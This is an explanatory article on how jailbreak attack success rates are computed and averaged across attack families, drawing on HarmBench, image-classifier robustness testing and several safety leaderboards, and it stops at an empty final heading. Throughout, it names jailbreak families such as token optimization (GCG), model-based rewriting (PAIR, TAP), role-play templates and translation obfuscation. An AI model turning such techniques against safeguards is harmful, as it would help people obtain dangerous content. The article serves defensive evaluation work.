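# How averaging attack success rates across jailbreak families distorts claims of robustness

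## How single responses become one attack success rate

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. Developers train chat models to refuse requests for things like malware or help with a weapon, and many also put filters around the model. But a model that refuses a plain request may comply when the same request is set inside a role-play, written in a rare language or combined with a string of odd characters. A defense is any measure meant to stop jailbreaks. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, sort defenses by when they act: some change the model's training, some screen or reword the prompt, some intervene while the model generates its answer, and some revise or block the answer before the user sees it.

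To test a defense, researchers take a benchmark, here a fixed list of harmful tasks, turn each task into a jailbreak and send it to the defended model. A *judge*, which can be a person, rule or model, decides whether each response counts as a success. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests, or of attempts, that the judge counts as successful. A *request* is one task from the benchmark before any attack changes its wording, and an *attempt* is one response drawn from the target model. Many studies also send each request unchanged as a baseline, called the *direct request*.

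In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, from the industry consortium MLCommons, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) put 264 requests to eight openly available models, first unchanged and then through eleven attacks. Unsafe responses rose from 11.08 percent to 18.65 percent under attack, an average gap of about 7.6 percentage points. That average does not show that the three smaller models got worse by roughly 21 points, while three of the five larger ones gave *fewer* unsafe responses under attack than without it.

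### Attack methods and families

An *attack method* is a named procedure for turning a request into a jailbreak, and an *attack family* is a group of methods that work similarly. In the token optimization family, an algorithm searches for a string of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) that makes a compliant answer more likely. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is the standard example. In rewriting by a language model, a second model rephrases the request, often over several rounds, as in PAIR and TAP. Human-written templates are fixed texts, many of them shared online, into which the attacker pastes the request. Obfuscation changes the form of the request, for instance by translating or encoding it. Repeated sampling sends the same request again, sometimes with different generation settings.

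These borders are a matter of convention, so an average by family depends on how the attacks were classified. Maple and colleagues use four families, eight categories and 17 mechanisms, and assign each attack to its dominant mechanism. Luo and Han use three categories, and *JailbreakRadar* (2024) sorts 17 methods into six. Luo and Han group GPTFuzzer, which generates jailbreak templates automatically, with TAP under model-based attacks. *JailbreakRadar* groups it with AutoDAN, a genetic search that starts from human-written templates, under "heuristic-based".

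### The outcome array

Every headline ASR is computed from a large array of zeros and ones. The entry y(i, m, k, r, j) is 1 if judge j counts the response to request i under method m, on attempt k of run r, as a success, and 0 if not. The first three indices follow the notation of Luo and Han, who number outcomes by request, attempt and attack variant. A *run* is one complete execution of the attack procedure from a fresh random seed; *The Great Pretender* (2026), a study of randomness in jailbreak testing, uses five seeds. The judge has its own index because different judges can score the same response differently. Each array covers one target, meaning one model with one defense and one set of generation settings, so a comparison of ten defenses needs ten arrays.

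The *attack budget* is the number of attempts or queries, or the amount of computation or money, that an attacker may use on one request. It usually differs between methods, so the array holds more responses per request for some methods than for others. In the main experiment of *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), one template method gets a single response per request, PAIR gets up to nine, and an iterative rewriting method gets up to 25. Most methods also have settings that someone must choose. Maple and colleagues tried the documented configurations of each attack on about 15 development requests and kept those with the highest success rates. Their figure therefore describes slightly tuned attacks, although most of the models under test were not used for the tuning.

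Many papers use only one run and one judge, which removes two of the five indices. The resulting rate doesn't reflect random variation between runs or disagreement about what counts as success. That disagreement can be large. When Maple and colleagues tried to reproduce published rates, they found no standard definition of a successful jailbreak. Depending on the study, a success is a response that contains no explicit refusal, one that makes a substantive attempt at the task, or one that fulfills the harmful purpose.

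### Collapsing the array by hand

The three remaining indices are request, method and attempt, and a small invented example illustrates them. Each of five requests is tried twice with each of three methods, in one run with one judge. Each cell gives the outcome of the first attempt, then the second.

| Request | Token optimization | Rewriting by a model | Human-written template | Any method, either attempt |
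|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| First attempt only | 20% | 40% | 0% | |
| Average of both attempts | 10% | 40% | 0% | |
| At least one success | 20% | 60% | 0% | 80% |

The first step is to decide how to count repeated attempts at the same request. *One-shot ASR* is the share of requests that succeed on a single attempt, so it uses only the first number in each cell of the table. Averaging over both attempts estimates the same per-attempt chance with less noise. *Best-of-K ASR* is the share of requests that succeed at least once in K attempts (here, K = 2). A stricter measure requires repeated success. *The Great Pretender* expresses ASR as a function of the number of repeat evaluations, and the rate can fall sharply between one and ten evaluations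 because prompts that passed once by chance no longer count. If both attempts in the table had to succeed, rewriting would score 20 percent and the other two methods 0 percent.

Each of these rules loses information. Best-of-2 counts request 1, which the model answered both times, the same as request 2, which it answered once. The average doesn't show how successes are spread across requests. Rewriting's 40 percent could come from two requests that always succeed or from four that succeed half the time. An attacker with two fresh, independent tries at each request would break 40 percent of the requests in the first case and, on average, 60 percent in the second, because each of the four would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.5², or 75 percent.

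The next step averages over requests. Adding up each column and dividing by five gives one rate per method, and with best-of-2 these are 20, 60 and 0 percent. The rates don't show which requests were broken or how harmful they were, so a success on a weapons request counts the same as a success on a rude poem. They also omit the overlap between methods. If token optimization had broken request 1 instead of request 4, its rate would still be 20 percent, but the share of requests open to at least one attack would have been 60 percent instead of 80, because rewriting had already broken request 1.

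The last step is to combine results across attack methods. *Mean ASR*, the usual headline figure, is the average of the methods' success rates, equally weighted unless the authors state otherwise. With best-of-2, it is (20 + 60 + 0) / 3, or 26.7 percent. *Strongest-attack ASR* is the rate of the most successful method in the test set, 60 percent. *Union ASR*, the share of requests on which at least one tested method succeeds, is 80 percent. The mean doesn't show how much the rates vary between methods. Rates of 20, 20 and 40 percent also average 26.7 percent, but their strongest-attack ASR is 40 percent instead of 60.

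The strongest-attack and union figures use the same two operations in a different order. For the former, one averages over requests and then takes the maximum over methods; for the latter, one takes the maximum within each request and averages afterward. It follows that, for the same data and the same rule about attempts,

mean ASR ≤ strongest-attack ASR ≤ union ASR.

The average success rate across methods cannot exceed the strongest method's rate, and that rate cannot exceed the union, which counts every request that at least one method breaks. The gaps can be large even within one method. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) treats the settings of an attack as separate variants and finds, across two attack families and three target models, that union coverage exceeds the success rate of the best single configuration by 18 to 33 percentage points.

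So the same thirty zeros and ones yield 6.7 percent (mean, both attempts must succeed), 16.7 percent (mean over all attempts), 20 percent (mean, first attempt), 26.7 percent (mean, best of two), 60 percent or 80 percent, and a paper could report any of these as "ASR". Nguyen and colleagues stress that the common version is a fraction of requests, not responses. Readers will often have to work this out from the method section. Luo and Han address the problem with one rule for every method, which counts a request as broken if any attempt with any variant succeeds within a query budget. Methods with more variants get fewer repetitions of each. The budget still ranges from 5 queries for some groups of attacks to 80 for others.

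### HarmBench, the model for later comparisons

Much of the present practice goes back to *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024). Its target models are long out of date, but its design is still current, and a 2026 study by Luo and Han uses its judge. Before *HarmBench*, papers on automated red teaming (the use of software to search for inputs that make a model misbehave) each had their own test. Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine evaluation setups. They also found that the number of tokens the target may generate, which nobody had standardized, could by itself change the ASR by up to 30 percent.

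HarmBench contains 510 harmful requests, called behaviors. Of these, 400 are text and 110 combine text with an image. The text set has 200 ordinary requests, 100 that come with a specific context, and 100 that ask for copyrighted material. The benchmark sets aside 100 behaviors for development and 410 for testing, and forbids tuning on the test set. Its first large comparison covered 18 red-teaming methods and 33 models and defenses.

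The pipeline has three steps. First, an attack method takes the behaviors and produces one or more test cases for each. The target model then answers every test case in up to 512 tokens, using greedy decoding, which picks the most probable next token at each step so that the same input always gives the same output. Finally, a classifier marks each answer as a success or a failure. For most behaviors, the classifier is a version of Llama 2 13B that the team trained for this task. It agreed with human labels 93.2 percent of the time, compared with 69.9 percent for the older method of searching answers for refusal phrases. For copyright behaviors, a separate program checks whether the answer contains the protected text. For the other behaviors, an answer succeeds if it is a clear attempt at the behavior. Malware with a bug still counts, because the team wanted to measure the safeguards and not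 the model's skill.

Greedy decoding reduces the array's attempt index to a single response for each test case. This saves a great deal of computation, but it doesn't account for users who press "regenerate". The formula then averages over all the test cases that a method produces for a behavior. For example, HarmBench runs PAP, which rewrites a request with different persuasion techniques, using its five best techniques and reports the average of the five. Nguyen and colleagues also run PAP with five techniques, but under two of their three judges a request counts as broken if any one of the five works, so those PAP results are not calculated the same way as HarmBench's.

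Mazeika and colleagues ranked both models and attacks by average ASR. Their chart also shows the distribution behind each average, and one of their main conclusions is that no model resisted every attack and no attack broke every model. But a ranking is easier to repeat than a distribution. Eight of the 15 text attacks also have no result for GPT-4, most of them token-optimization methods that need access to a model's weights, so an average over the available results would cover a different set of attacks for GPT-4 than for an open model.

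The comparison concentrates on defenses built into the model. It deliberately leaves out external filters because a fair test of a filter needs an *adaptive attack*, one designed or tuned against the particular defense being tested, which a fixed set of attacks cannot provide.

### What the rate is an estimate of

HarmBench standardized the procedure. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a position paper at the NeurIPS conference, examines whether the resulting numbers support a comparison. It uses the statistical distinction between an estimate, which is the number a study computes, and an *estimand*, the quantity in the world that the number is meant to estimate. If one jailbreak scores 65 percent in a test and another scores 40 percent, the first did better in that test. The claim that it is the better jailbreak depends on the estimands,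 because it is about requests and responses outside the test.

Chouldechova and colleagues draw an analogy to a medical trial in which 65 percent of patients survive on a new treatment and 40 percent on the standard one, but survival is measured after two years for the new treatment and after three for the standard one. Any reviewer would reject the comparison. Adding more patients would not help, because even a highly statistically significant difference would not show which treatment is better. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparisons of this kind are common in jailbreak research. Their main example is a published comparison between one response per request and the best of 392.

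The estimand depends on the *threat model*, a statement of who attacks and with what goals, knowledge and resources. Chouldechova and colleagues give it three parts. The first is a success criterion, s, that defines which responses truly count as harmful. The judge is a stand-in for s, usually an imperfect one. The second is a distribution of goals, from which the benchmark's requests are supposed to be a sample. The third is the set of conditions under which the attacker works, such as access to the weights. Together with the rule for combining attempts and methods, these parts define the probability of success that the ASR is meant to estimate.

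Two ASRs can then be compared if two conditions hold. *Conceptual coherence* requires that their estimands be comparable, as when two-year survival is compared with two-year survival. *Measurement validity* requires that each ASR measure its estimand. Validity can fail even when everything looks standardized, because a judge may make more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's, or because the requests may not be harmful in the first place. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests that *JailbreakRadar* files under political activities with the OpenAI usage policy they were supposed to violate. Full compliance would have been a clear violation in one case, a borderline one in seven, and no violation in two, so a high ASR on these requests is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

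This argument applies to comparisons of attack success rates, including any claim that one defense is more robust than another. It doesn't apply to red teaming that only looks for vulnerabilities, because a single successful jailbreak proves that a vulnerability exists, whatever quantity the attack success rate is meant to estimate.

Chouldechova and colleagues list six estimands that jailbreak papers call ASR. These include the chance that a single response succeeds, the chance that at least one of K responses does, the chance that at least one of several transformations of the request works, and the success rate of the best single transformation. An average over different attack methods is not on the list. The equally weighted mean can still be interpreted as the success probability of an attacker who picks one of the tested methods for each request, with equal probability. In HarmBench,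 this attacker might optimize tokens against the model's own weights for one request and paste the next into an old template from the internet. The list of methods is therefore part of the threat model, and two papers that average over different lists estimate different quantities, even if they use the same requests, settings and judge.

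## Averages over attack families and the weights inside them

An attacker who picks among the tested methods with equal probability is only one of many attackers that an average could describe. The general form is a weighted mean, which multiplies each method's success rate by a weight and adds up the results:

weighted mean ASR = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_M a_M.

Here a₁ is the share of requests that succeed with the first of M methods, and so on. The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. Mean ASR sets every weight to 1/M, so the influence of a kind of attack depends on how many versions of it are in the test. Anyone who uses equal weights to measure risk therefore assumes that a kind of attack matters in proportion to the number of variants that researchers published and someone chose to include.

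### Equal weight per method or per family

Of the 16 methods that Mazeika and colleagues ran on text models in HarmBench, seven are token optimization: PEZ, GBDA, UAT, AutoPrompt and three variants of GCG. Human-written jailbreaks count as one method, and so does the direct request. Under equal weights, token optimization makes up 44 percent of the average and GCG alone makes up 19 percent, while human-written jailbreaks make up 6 percent. That mix is reasonable for comparing research algorithms, but using it to represent how people attack chatbots requires a justification.

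The usual alternative is to average within each family, then across families. In their survey of earlier work, Mazeika and colleagues sort automated methods into text optimization, language-model optimizers, and custom templates or pipelines. The table adds human-written jailbreaks as a fourth family and leaves out the direct request.

| Family | Methods | Weight if methods count equally | Weight if families count equally |
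|---|---|---|---|
| Token optimization | 7 | 47% | 25% |
| Language-model optimizers, such as PAIR and TAP | 5 | 33% | 25% |
| Custom templates or pipelines (AutoDAN, PAP) | 2 | 13% | 25% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 1 | 7% | 25% |

Suppose every method succeeds on 40 percent of requests against an undefended model, and a new filter blocks all token optimization attacks but no others. The average over methods falls from 40 to 21 percent, so a paper could report that the filter nearly halves the attack success rate. The average over families falls only to 30 percent.

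Equal weight per family isn't neutral either. One could group AutoDAN with the human-written templates it starts from, and PAP with the language-model optimizers, since a language model does PAP's rewriting. That would leave three families and reduce the weight of the original human-written entry from 25 to 17 percent.

Regrouping also changes averages in real data. Nguyen and colleagues report a mean of 26.8 percent for eight attacks on three models when a Qwen3 model judges how specific and convincing each answer is. One can sort the attacks into four families: token optimization (GCG), rewriting (PAP, PAIR and a method simply called rewriting), templates (DeepInception, AutoDAN and an attack that puts sample dialogues before the request) and obfuscation (translation into rarely used languages). With equal weight per family, the mean falls to 22.8 percent, mostly because translation, which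 succeeds in only 2.7 percent of cases, now has a weight of one quarter instead of one eighth.

A less arbitrary approach would use the results to find out which tests overlap. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues fitted a statistical model from psychological testing to eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models, partly because aggregated scores are hard to interpret when benchmarks duplicate one another and correlate heavily. They studied whole benchmarks, but attack methods have the same problem, since two methods that succeed on the same requests against the same models amount to one method with double weight.

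### When weights can reverse a ranking

Not every comparison depends on the weights. Let d₁ be the success rate of method 1 against defense B minus its success rate against defense A, and define d₂, d₃ and so on in the same way. A positive value means that A is better on that method. B's weighted mean then exceeds A's by

w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w_M d_M.

If A is at least as good as B on every method, none of the d's is negative. The weights aren't negative either, so the sum cannot be negative, and no choice of weights puts B ahead. If B is strictly better on one method, that method's d is negative, and giving the method all the weight makes the sum negative and puts B ahead. A weight close enough to 1 has the same effect, because the sum changes smoothly with the weights. A ranking therefore holds for every choice of weights exactly when one defense is at least as good as the other on every method.

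Suppose token optimization succeeds on 5 percent of requests against A and 30 percent against B, while rewriting succeeds on 50 percent against A and 20 percent against B. With weight w on token optimization, A's average is 50 − 45w and B's is 20 + 10w. A has the lower average only when w exceeds 6/11, or about 54.5 percent.

| Weight on token optimization | A's average | B's average | Better defense |
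|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 27.5% | 25.0% | B |
| 6/11 | 25.5% | 25.5% | Tie |
| 7/12 | 23.8% | 25.8% | A |

The weights in this table are ordinary. A test that gives equal weight to each of HarmBench's seven token-optimization methods and five language-model optimizers gives token optimization a total weight of 7/12. If every method performs at its family's rate, A wins. Removing one of the three GCG variants lowers the weight to 6/11 and produces a tie. Removing another makes B win, although neither defense has changed. Similarly, in HarmBench's own results, R2D2, a model that Mazeika and colleagues trained against GCG, ranks first on the average of the three GCG variants but third on the average of a larger set of attacks.

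The same calculation can also show that a ranking holds under most reasonable weightings. With the Qwen3 judge, the eight attacks of Nguyen and colleagues average 10.0 percent on Llama 2, 23.3 percent on Qwen3-8B and 47.3 percent on Vicuna. Llama 2 does better than Vicuna on all eight, so no weighting can reverse their order. Vicuna beats Qwen3-8B only on DeepInception, a science-fiction template, by 32 percent to 50. If the other seven attacks share the remaining weight equally, Vicuna moves ahead only when DeepInception gets more than 62.5 percent of the weight. Qwen3-8B beats Llama 2 only on translation, by a single request out of 50, and translation would need more than 88.5 percent of the weight under the same split to put Qwen3-8B ahead. Either weighting would be hard to defend, so the order of the three models is close to settled for these attacks and this judge.

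A reader can work out these thresholds only if a paper reports a rate for each method or family. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, a report on 15 models, recommends publishing the ASR for each family of attack strategies with every model release. This takes almost no extra work, since anyone who has computed a mean already has the numbers.

Some evaluators change the kind of average instead. HiveTrace ranks guardrails, which are filters that screen prompts or answers, by a harmonic mean. For N scores, this is N divided by the sum of their reciprocals, and low scores pull it down further than they would an ordinary average. A resists 95 percent of token-optimization attacks and 50 percent of attacks from language-model optimizers, while B resists 70 and 80 percent. The harmonic mean raises the weight that token optimization must carry for A to win from 54.5 to 66.6 percent. With seven token-optimization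 methods and five language-model optimizers, this changes the winner from A to B.

HiveTrace's claim that with this formula "easy sets cannot hide a poor result" is too strong. A guardrail that scores 99 percent on nine datasets and 50 percent on a tenth has an ordinary mean of 94.1 percent and a harmonic mean of 90.2 percent, which still looks good. Both formulas have the same condition for a stable ranking, since neither average can fall when a score rises.

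### Pooled responses and Simpson's paradox

So far, both defenses have had the same weights. When researchers instead pool their results, dividing the number of successful responses by the total number of responses, each method's weight is its share of the responses, which can differ between defenses.

In the next example, defense C is better than defense D against both attack families. The researchers test D with 400 prompts from each family. They test C with 400 rewritten prompts but only 40 token-optimization prompts, perhaps to save computation. Mazeika and colleagues found that GCG needs about 20 minutes on an A100, a data-center chip, to produce one test case for a 7-billion-parameter model. At that speed, 400 test cases take more than five days on one chip.

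| Defense | Token optimization | Rewriting | Pooled rate | Mean of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2 of 40 (5%) | 160 of 400 (40%) | 162 of 440 (36.8%) | 22.5% |
| D | 40 of 400 (10%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 240 of 800 (30.0%) | 30.0% |

The pooled rate makes C look worse, although C is better in both columns. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. It happens here because the pooled rates weight the attack families differently for each defense. Token optimization, on which both defenses do well, accounts for half of D's responses but only one eleventh of C's. The pooled rates therefore compare C's performance against mostly hard attacks with D's performance against an even mix.

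The same protocol can produce unequal samples for different defenses. Nguyen and colleagues let PAIR stop once it succeeds, and a procedure like this sends more prompts to a strong defense than to a weak one. If someone then pools all responses, PAIR gets more weight in the strong defense's average. Nguyen and colleagues avoid this by counting requests, so each method has 50 outcomes per model however many responses it used.

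The remedy is to compute a rate for each method first and then apply the same weights to every defense. A method with no result for one defense has to be left out for all of them. Otherwise its weight is zero for that defense and positive for the others, which is the most extreme form of unequal sampling.

### Weak attacks and direct requests

An average also depends on attacks that hardly ever work. If M methods average a percent and someone adds another with a success rate of b percent, the new average is

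a − (a − b) / (M + 1).

Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks, whose success rates average 68.3 percent when the judge counts every answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success. Under the same rule, the unchanged requests succeed 12.7 percent of the time. Including them as a ninth row lowers the average by 6.2 points, to 62.1 percent. With the other two judges, the same change lowers the average from 20.0 to 17.9 percent and from 26.8 to 24.7 percent. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that anyone who reports an average has to state which cases it includes.

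Most tests of a defense should report the direct request, sent without any attack, in its own column. It is the baseline for measuring how much the attacks add, and an average that includes it can't show that difference. HarmBench lists the direct request among its 16 text methods. Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard gives it all the weight by sending HarmBench's 400 text requests directly. It scores the answers with a different judge but also reports the results under the name HarmBench.

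Outdated attacks lower an average in the same way. In 2026, the cloud company Ubicloud tested four current models on stored PAIR and GCG prompts from JailbreakBench, a public collection. Three of the four had no successful jailbreaks. Stored prompts are easy to run and make a test look broad. But if a new attack succeeds on 60 percent of requests and five old ones never succeed, the mean is 10 percent. A paper that reports only this mean makes the model look fairly robust, even though one available attack succeeds on most requests.

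This kind of dilution distorts rankings less than it distorts statements about how safe a model is. If the five old attacks fail against two defenses, and the new one succeeds on 60 percent of requests against the first and 30 percent against the second, the averages are 10 and 5 percent. The averages preserve the order and the ratio, but they shrink the gap from 30 points to 5.

Averaging distorts the result more when a paper compares a defended model with an undefended one. Suppose the five old attacks each succeed on 40 percent of requests without the defense and on none with it, while the new attack succeeds on 60 percent either way. The mean falls from 43.3 to 10 percent, a 77 percent reduction, even though the defense does nothing against the most successful attack in the test.

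The choice of requests also weights the average. Mazeika and colleagues found relatively low success rates on HarmBench's copyright requests, which have a stricter judge, and considerably higher rates on requests that come with a specific context. A developer who cares little about song lyrics could reasonably drop the copyright requests, and the average success rate would probably rise without any change in the model.

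### The case for the mean

A mean weighted by a known mix of attacks is the right figure for estimating how often those attacks will succeed. Suppose that of 10,000 jailbreak attempts a month, 70 percent use token optimization and 30 percent use rewriting. Against defense A, which these attacks break at rates of 5 and 50 percent, the expected number of successes is 10,000 × (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.50), or 1,850. Against B, with rates of 30 and 20 percent, it is 2,700. A company needs this number to plan how many incidents its staff will handle. Strongest-attack ASR, which is 50 percent for A and 30 percent for B, would overstate the number of successes and make B look better, even though A would allow fewer.

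The argument assumes that the choice of method is unrelated to the choice of request. If people who want help with a weapon use different methods from people who want an insulting poem, the calculation needs a weight for each combination of method and request. The argument also assumes that successes are about equally harmful. If they aren't, the weights have to include harm as well as frequency.

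The remaining assumption, that the mix of attacks stays the same when the defense changes, is the hardest to defend because attackers notice what fails. If A is deployed and its attackers shift from 70 percent token optimization to 70 percent rewriting, the expected attack success rate against A rises from 18.5 to 36.5 percent. Attackers facing B have no reason to switch, because token optimization is already the better method against it, so B stays at 27 percent. A was the better defense under the old mix but is now clearly worse than B. A mean with fixed weights suits attackers who don't learn or share what they find, so it fits automated spam better than a determined person.

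Weights measured from data on real attacks could at least replace equal weights. The best source would be the logs of companies that run chatbots, but a company can only count the jailbreaks it detects, so weights based on its logs would be too low for the methods that get past its filters.

Public data cover part of the problem. Arena, a company that ranks models by user votes, released a safety leaderboard for AI agents in December 2026. *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes how Arena drew 735 harmful requests from 180,000 real conversations and gave each request five times to 15 openly available models. The models complied in about 15 percent of runs on average, with rates of 18.9 percent for fraud and 11.6 percent for cyberattacks. This average still depends on the mix of topics, but the mix comes from real user requests. Simpson's paradox cannot arise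 between the models because each received the same requests the same number of times. However, the data don't show which jailbreak methods people use, which is the information needed to weight attack families.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* takes its attacks from public red-teaming contests and lists 8.5 million red-teaming conversations. Contestants try to win, so their attacks reflect what skilled, motivated people do, and probably not what an ordinary user tries first. The tracker reports a separate result for each type of hazard. Gemini 4 Neon, for instance, has a 5.7 percent chance of being broken within one attempt for chemical weapons and a 6.2 percent chance for biological weapons.

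Weights could also be based on cost, since more people can afford a cheap attack. FAR.AI, a research organization, estimated such costs in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every domain tested. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no such attack and estimated that finding one would probably cost more than $14,000. Some of the successful jailbreaks used building blocks from public forums and code repositories that a person could find in about fifteen minutes. A rare method this easy to assemble could quickly become common, which is a reason not to base its weight only on past use.

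### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Composite safety scores raise the same questions on a larger scale. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* introduced one, the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, on December 1, 2026. The index combines versions of four public evaluations (FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench) with AA-Safety-Adversarial, the company's own test of whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. A higher score is better, and models also earn credit for answering harmless requests, so the index is not an attack success rate.

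The index gives some risk areas zero weight by design. Its taxonomy has five areas: cybersecurity, data protection, content, human-AI interaction and bias. This version covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, such as offensive cyber operations, child abuse and weapons of mass destruction, and leaves data protection, human-AI interaction and bias for later versions. Artificial Analysis says it omitted areas where the right response is a matter of judgment or depends heavily on context. That is a sensible way to begin, but a high score provides no information about those areas.

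The index combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the compliance rate on harmless ones. Without the second rate, a model that refused everything would come first. Artificial Analysis uses what it calls a refusal-weighted mean, which gives refusals more weight because the harms are so serious. Suppose one model refuses 98 percent of harmful requests and answers 80 percent of harmless ones, while another refuses 90 percent and answers 95 percent. In a weighted arithmetic mean, the stricter model comes first only if refusals have more than 15/23, or about 65 percent, of the weight. The ranking therefore changes between weights of 60 and 70 percent, even though both favor refusals.

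The type of mean matters too. An arithmetic mean that puts 70 percent of the weight on refusals gives a model that refuses everything 70 points out of 100. HiveTrace combines the same two considerations, blocking harmful content and passing safe content, in a harmonic mean, so a guardrail that blocks everything gets zero.

The index measures resistance to jailbreaks with more than one evaluation. One of them, *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), introduced 500 prompts that experts wrote to get past safeguards, each with its own list of four to seven yes-or-no questions for scoring responses. Scale AI, which maintains the benchmark, pairs every adversarial prompt with a harmless one to detect excessive refusal. The index therefore combines expert-written attacks with Artificial Analysis' own set of techniques, and a defense that worked against only one of these would get partial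 credit.

AA-Safety-Adversarial has the same weighting problem at a lower level, because its single score averages over several attack techniques. Its effect on the total is also limited. In an index that weighted five evaluations equally, a model that failed one completely would lose at most 20 points out of 100. Someone choosing a model mainly for its resistance to jailbreaks would need the adversarial score on its own, preferably broken down by technique.

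The models in the index are also not all tested with the same protections. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. It does this because its threat model is a motivated person who uses each model in whatever way is available to them, and anyone who downloads a model can leave the filters out. The ranking therefore doesn't show how safe an open-weight model would be behind a company's own filter.

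## Worst-case figures and the case for and against them

One way to avoid choosing weights is to report the worst case, but that phrase can mean three different quantities. Two of them, strongest-attack ASR and union ASR, depend only on the methods in the test. The *true worst case* is the share of requests that at least one attack could break, out of all the attacks that the threat model allows, including those that nobody has thought of yet. For the same requests, judge and budget,

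mean ASR ≤ strongest-attack ASR ≤ union ASR ≤ true worst case.

The last step holds because the tested methods are among the allowed ones, so any request they break also counts toward the true worst case. The definition has to include the budget because a language model that samples its answers without restriction gives every possible text some tiny probability. With unlimited attempts and no filter, an attacker would eventually get any answer, and the true worst case would be 100 percent for every such model.

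Each figure describes a different attacker. The mean describes an attacker who picks methods at random, and strongest-attack ASR describes one who tests the methods in advance and then uses the best one for every request. Union ASR describes an attacker who can tell when a method has failed and moves on to the next. The true worst case describes one who always finds a working attack if one exists.

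### How overlap between methods changes the union

Suppose three methods each succeed on 20 of 100 requests. The mean and maximum success rates are both 20 percent, but the union (the share of requests that at least one method breaks) depends on how much their successes overlap.

| Overlap between the three methods | Mean | Strongest | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three break the same 20 requests | 20% | 20% | 20% |
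| Two break the same 20, the third breaks 20 others | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Successes are statistically independent | 20% | 20% | about 49% |
| No two methods break the same request | 20% | 20% | 60% |

The union is at least the largest individual rate and at most the sum of the rates or 100 percent, whichever is smaller. *New CleverHans Feature* (Goodfellow, 2018) describes the extreme case, in which each method works on exactly one input and no two methods share an input. With 1,000 methods and 1,000 inputs, the strongest method has a success rate of 0.1 percent, but the union is 100 percent.

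The choice between these figures can reverse a ranking in real data. *Jailbroken* (2023), an early study of why safety training fails, tested its three best methods on 317 requests.

| Model | Three methods | Mean | Strongest | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93%, 86%, 86% | 88.3% | 93% | 96% |
| Claude v1.3 | 87%, 89%, 0% | 58.7% | 89% | 99% |

Claude v1.3 looks much safer than GPT-4 by the mean and slightly safer by the strongest attack, but slightly less safe by the union. The method that never succeeded against Claude was a role-play template, and there is evidence that Claude's developers had trained it to refuse harmful role play. That training blocked one method but protected few requests, because the other two methods together still broke almost all of them. The three-point difference in the union is only about ten requests, which is weak evidence that GPT-4 was safer but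 much better evidence that the 30-point difference in the mean was misleading about an attacker who could try all three methods.

### Worst-case testing of image classifiers

The practice of counting an input as safe only if every attack fails comes from research on image classifiers, programs that label pictures. An attacker changes an image slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. The usual measure is *robust accuracy*, the share of images the classifier still labels correctly under attack, so a lower figure means a more successful attack.

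DeepSec, a platform for comparing defenses, ranked them by their average result over many attacks. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, Carlini (2019) objected that security requires worst-case analysis. On one image set, DeepSec's average put a defense called NAT first, although earlier attacks had shown it to be weaker than a rival defense. Carlini also found mistakes in how DeepSec implemented several attacks and the rival defense, which may also have affected the ranking. But even with correct code, the average had no sensible interpretation, because it described an attacker who picks a type of image distortion at random and then an attack at random, and "no attacker would follow this protocol" (Carlini, 2019).

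Goodfellow had already argued that even the strongest attack's rate was not enough. He recommended a method called attack bundling, which takes the worst result across attacks for each input before averaging. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) similarly defined worst-case risk as the greatest loss that an allowed change can cause for each input, averaged over inputs. They noted that this is usually intractable to compute exactly, so researchers have to approximate it with the attacks they have.

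*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) turned the idea into a standard test called AutoAttack. It combines four attacks: two searches that follow the model's gradients, one that looks for the smallest change to the image that fools the model, and one random search that uses only the model's output scores. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. The attacks have fixed settings, so bad tuning can't weaken the test. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models with published defenses. For all but one, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 the drop was more than 10 percentage points.

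Their results for a model by Xiao and colleagues, together with a later result from RobustBench (a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack), show all the measures in order.

| How robust accuracy was calculated | Result |
|---|---|
| Figure in the defense's own paper | 52.4% |
| Mean over AutoAttack's four attacks | 43.0% |
| Strongest of the four | 20.4% |
| Union of the four | 18.5% |
| Random search with 30 starting points instead of one | 7.4% |

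Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, obtained the last figure after noticing that the random search did better than the gradient-based attacks, a sign that something is interfering with the gradients. AutoAttack now prints a warning when this happens. The true worst case for this model is 7.4 percent or lower.

RobustBench uses worst-case figures for some evaluations, but for common image corruptions, such as those that occur naturally, it averages accuracy over types and severities because no attacker is choosing them. The case for a worst-case figure therefore depends on whether someone is choosing the attack.

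### What carries over to language models

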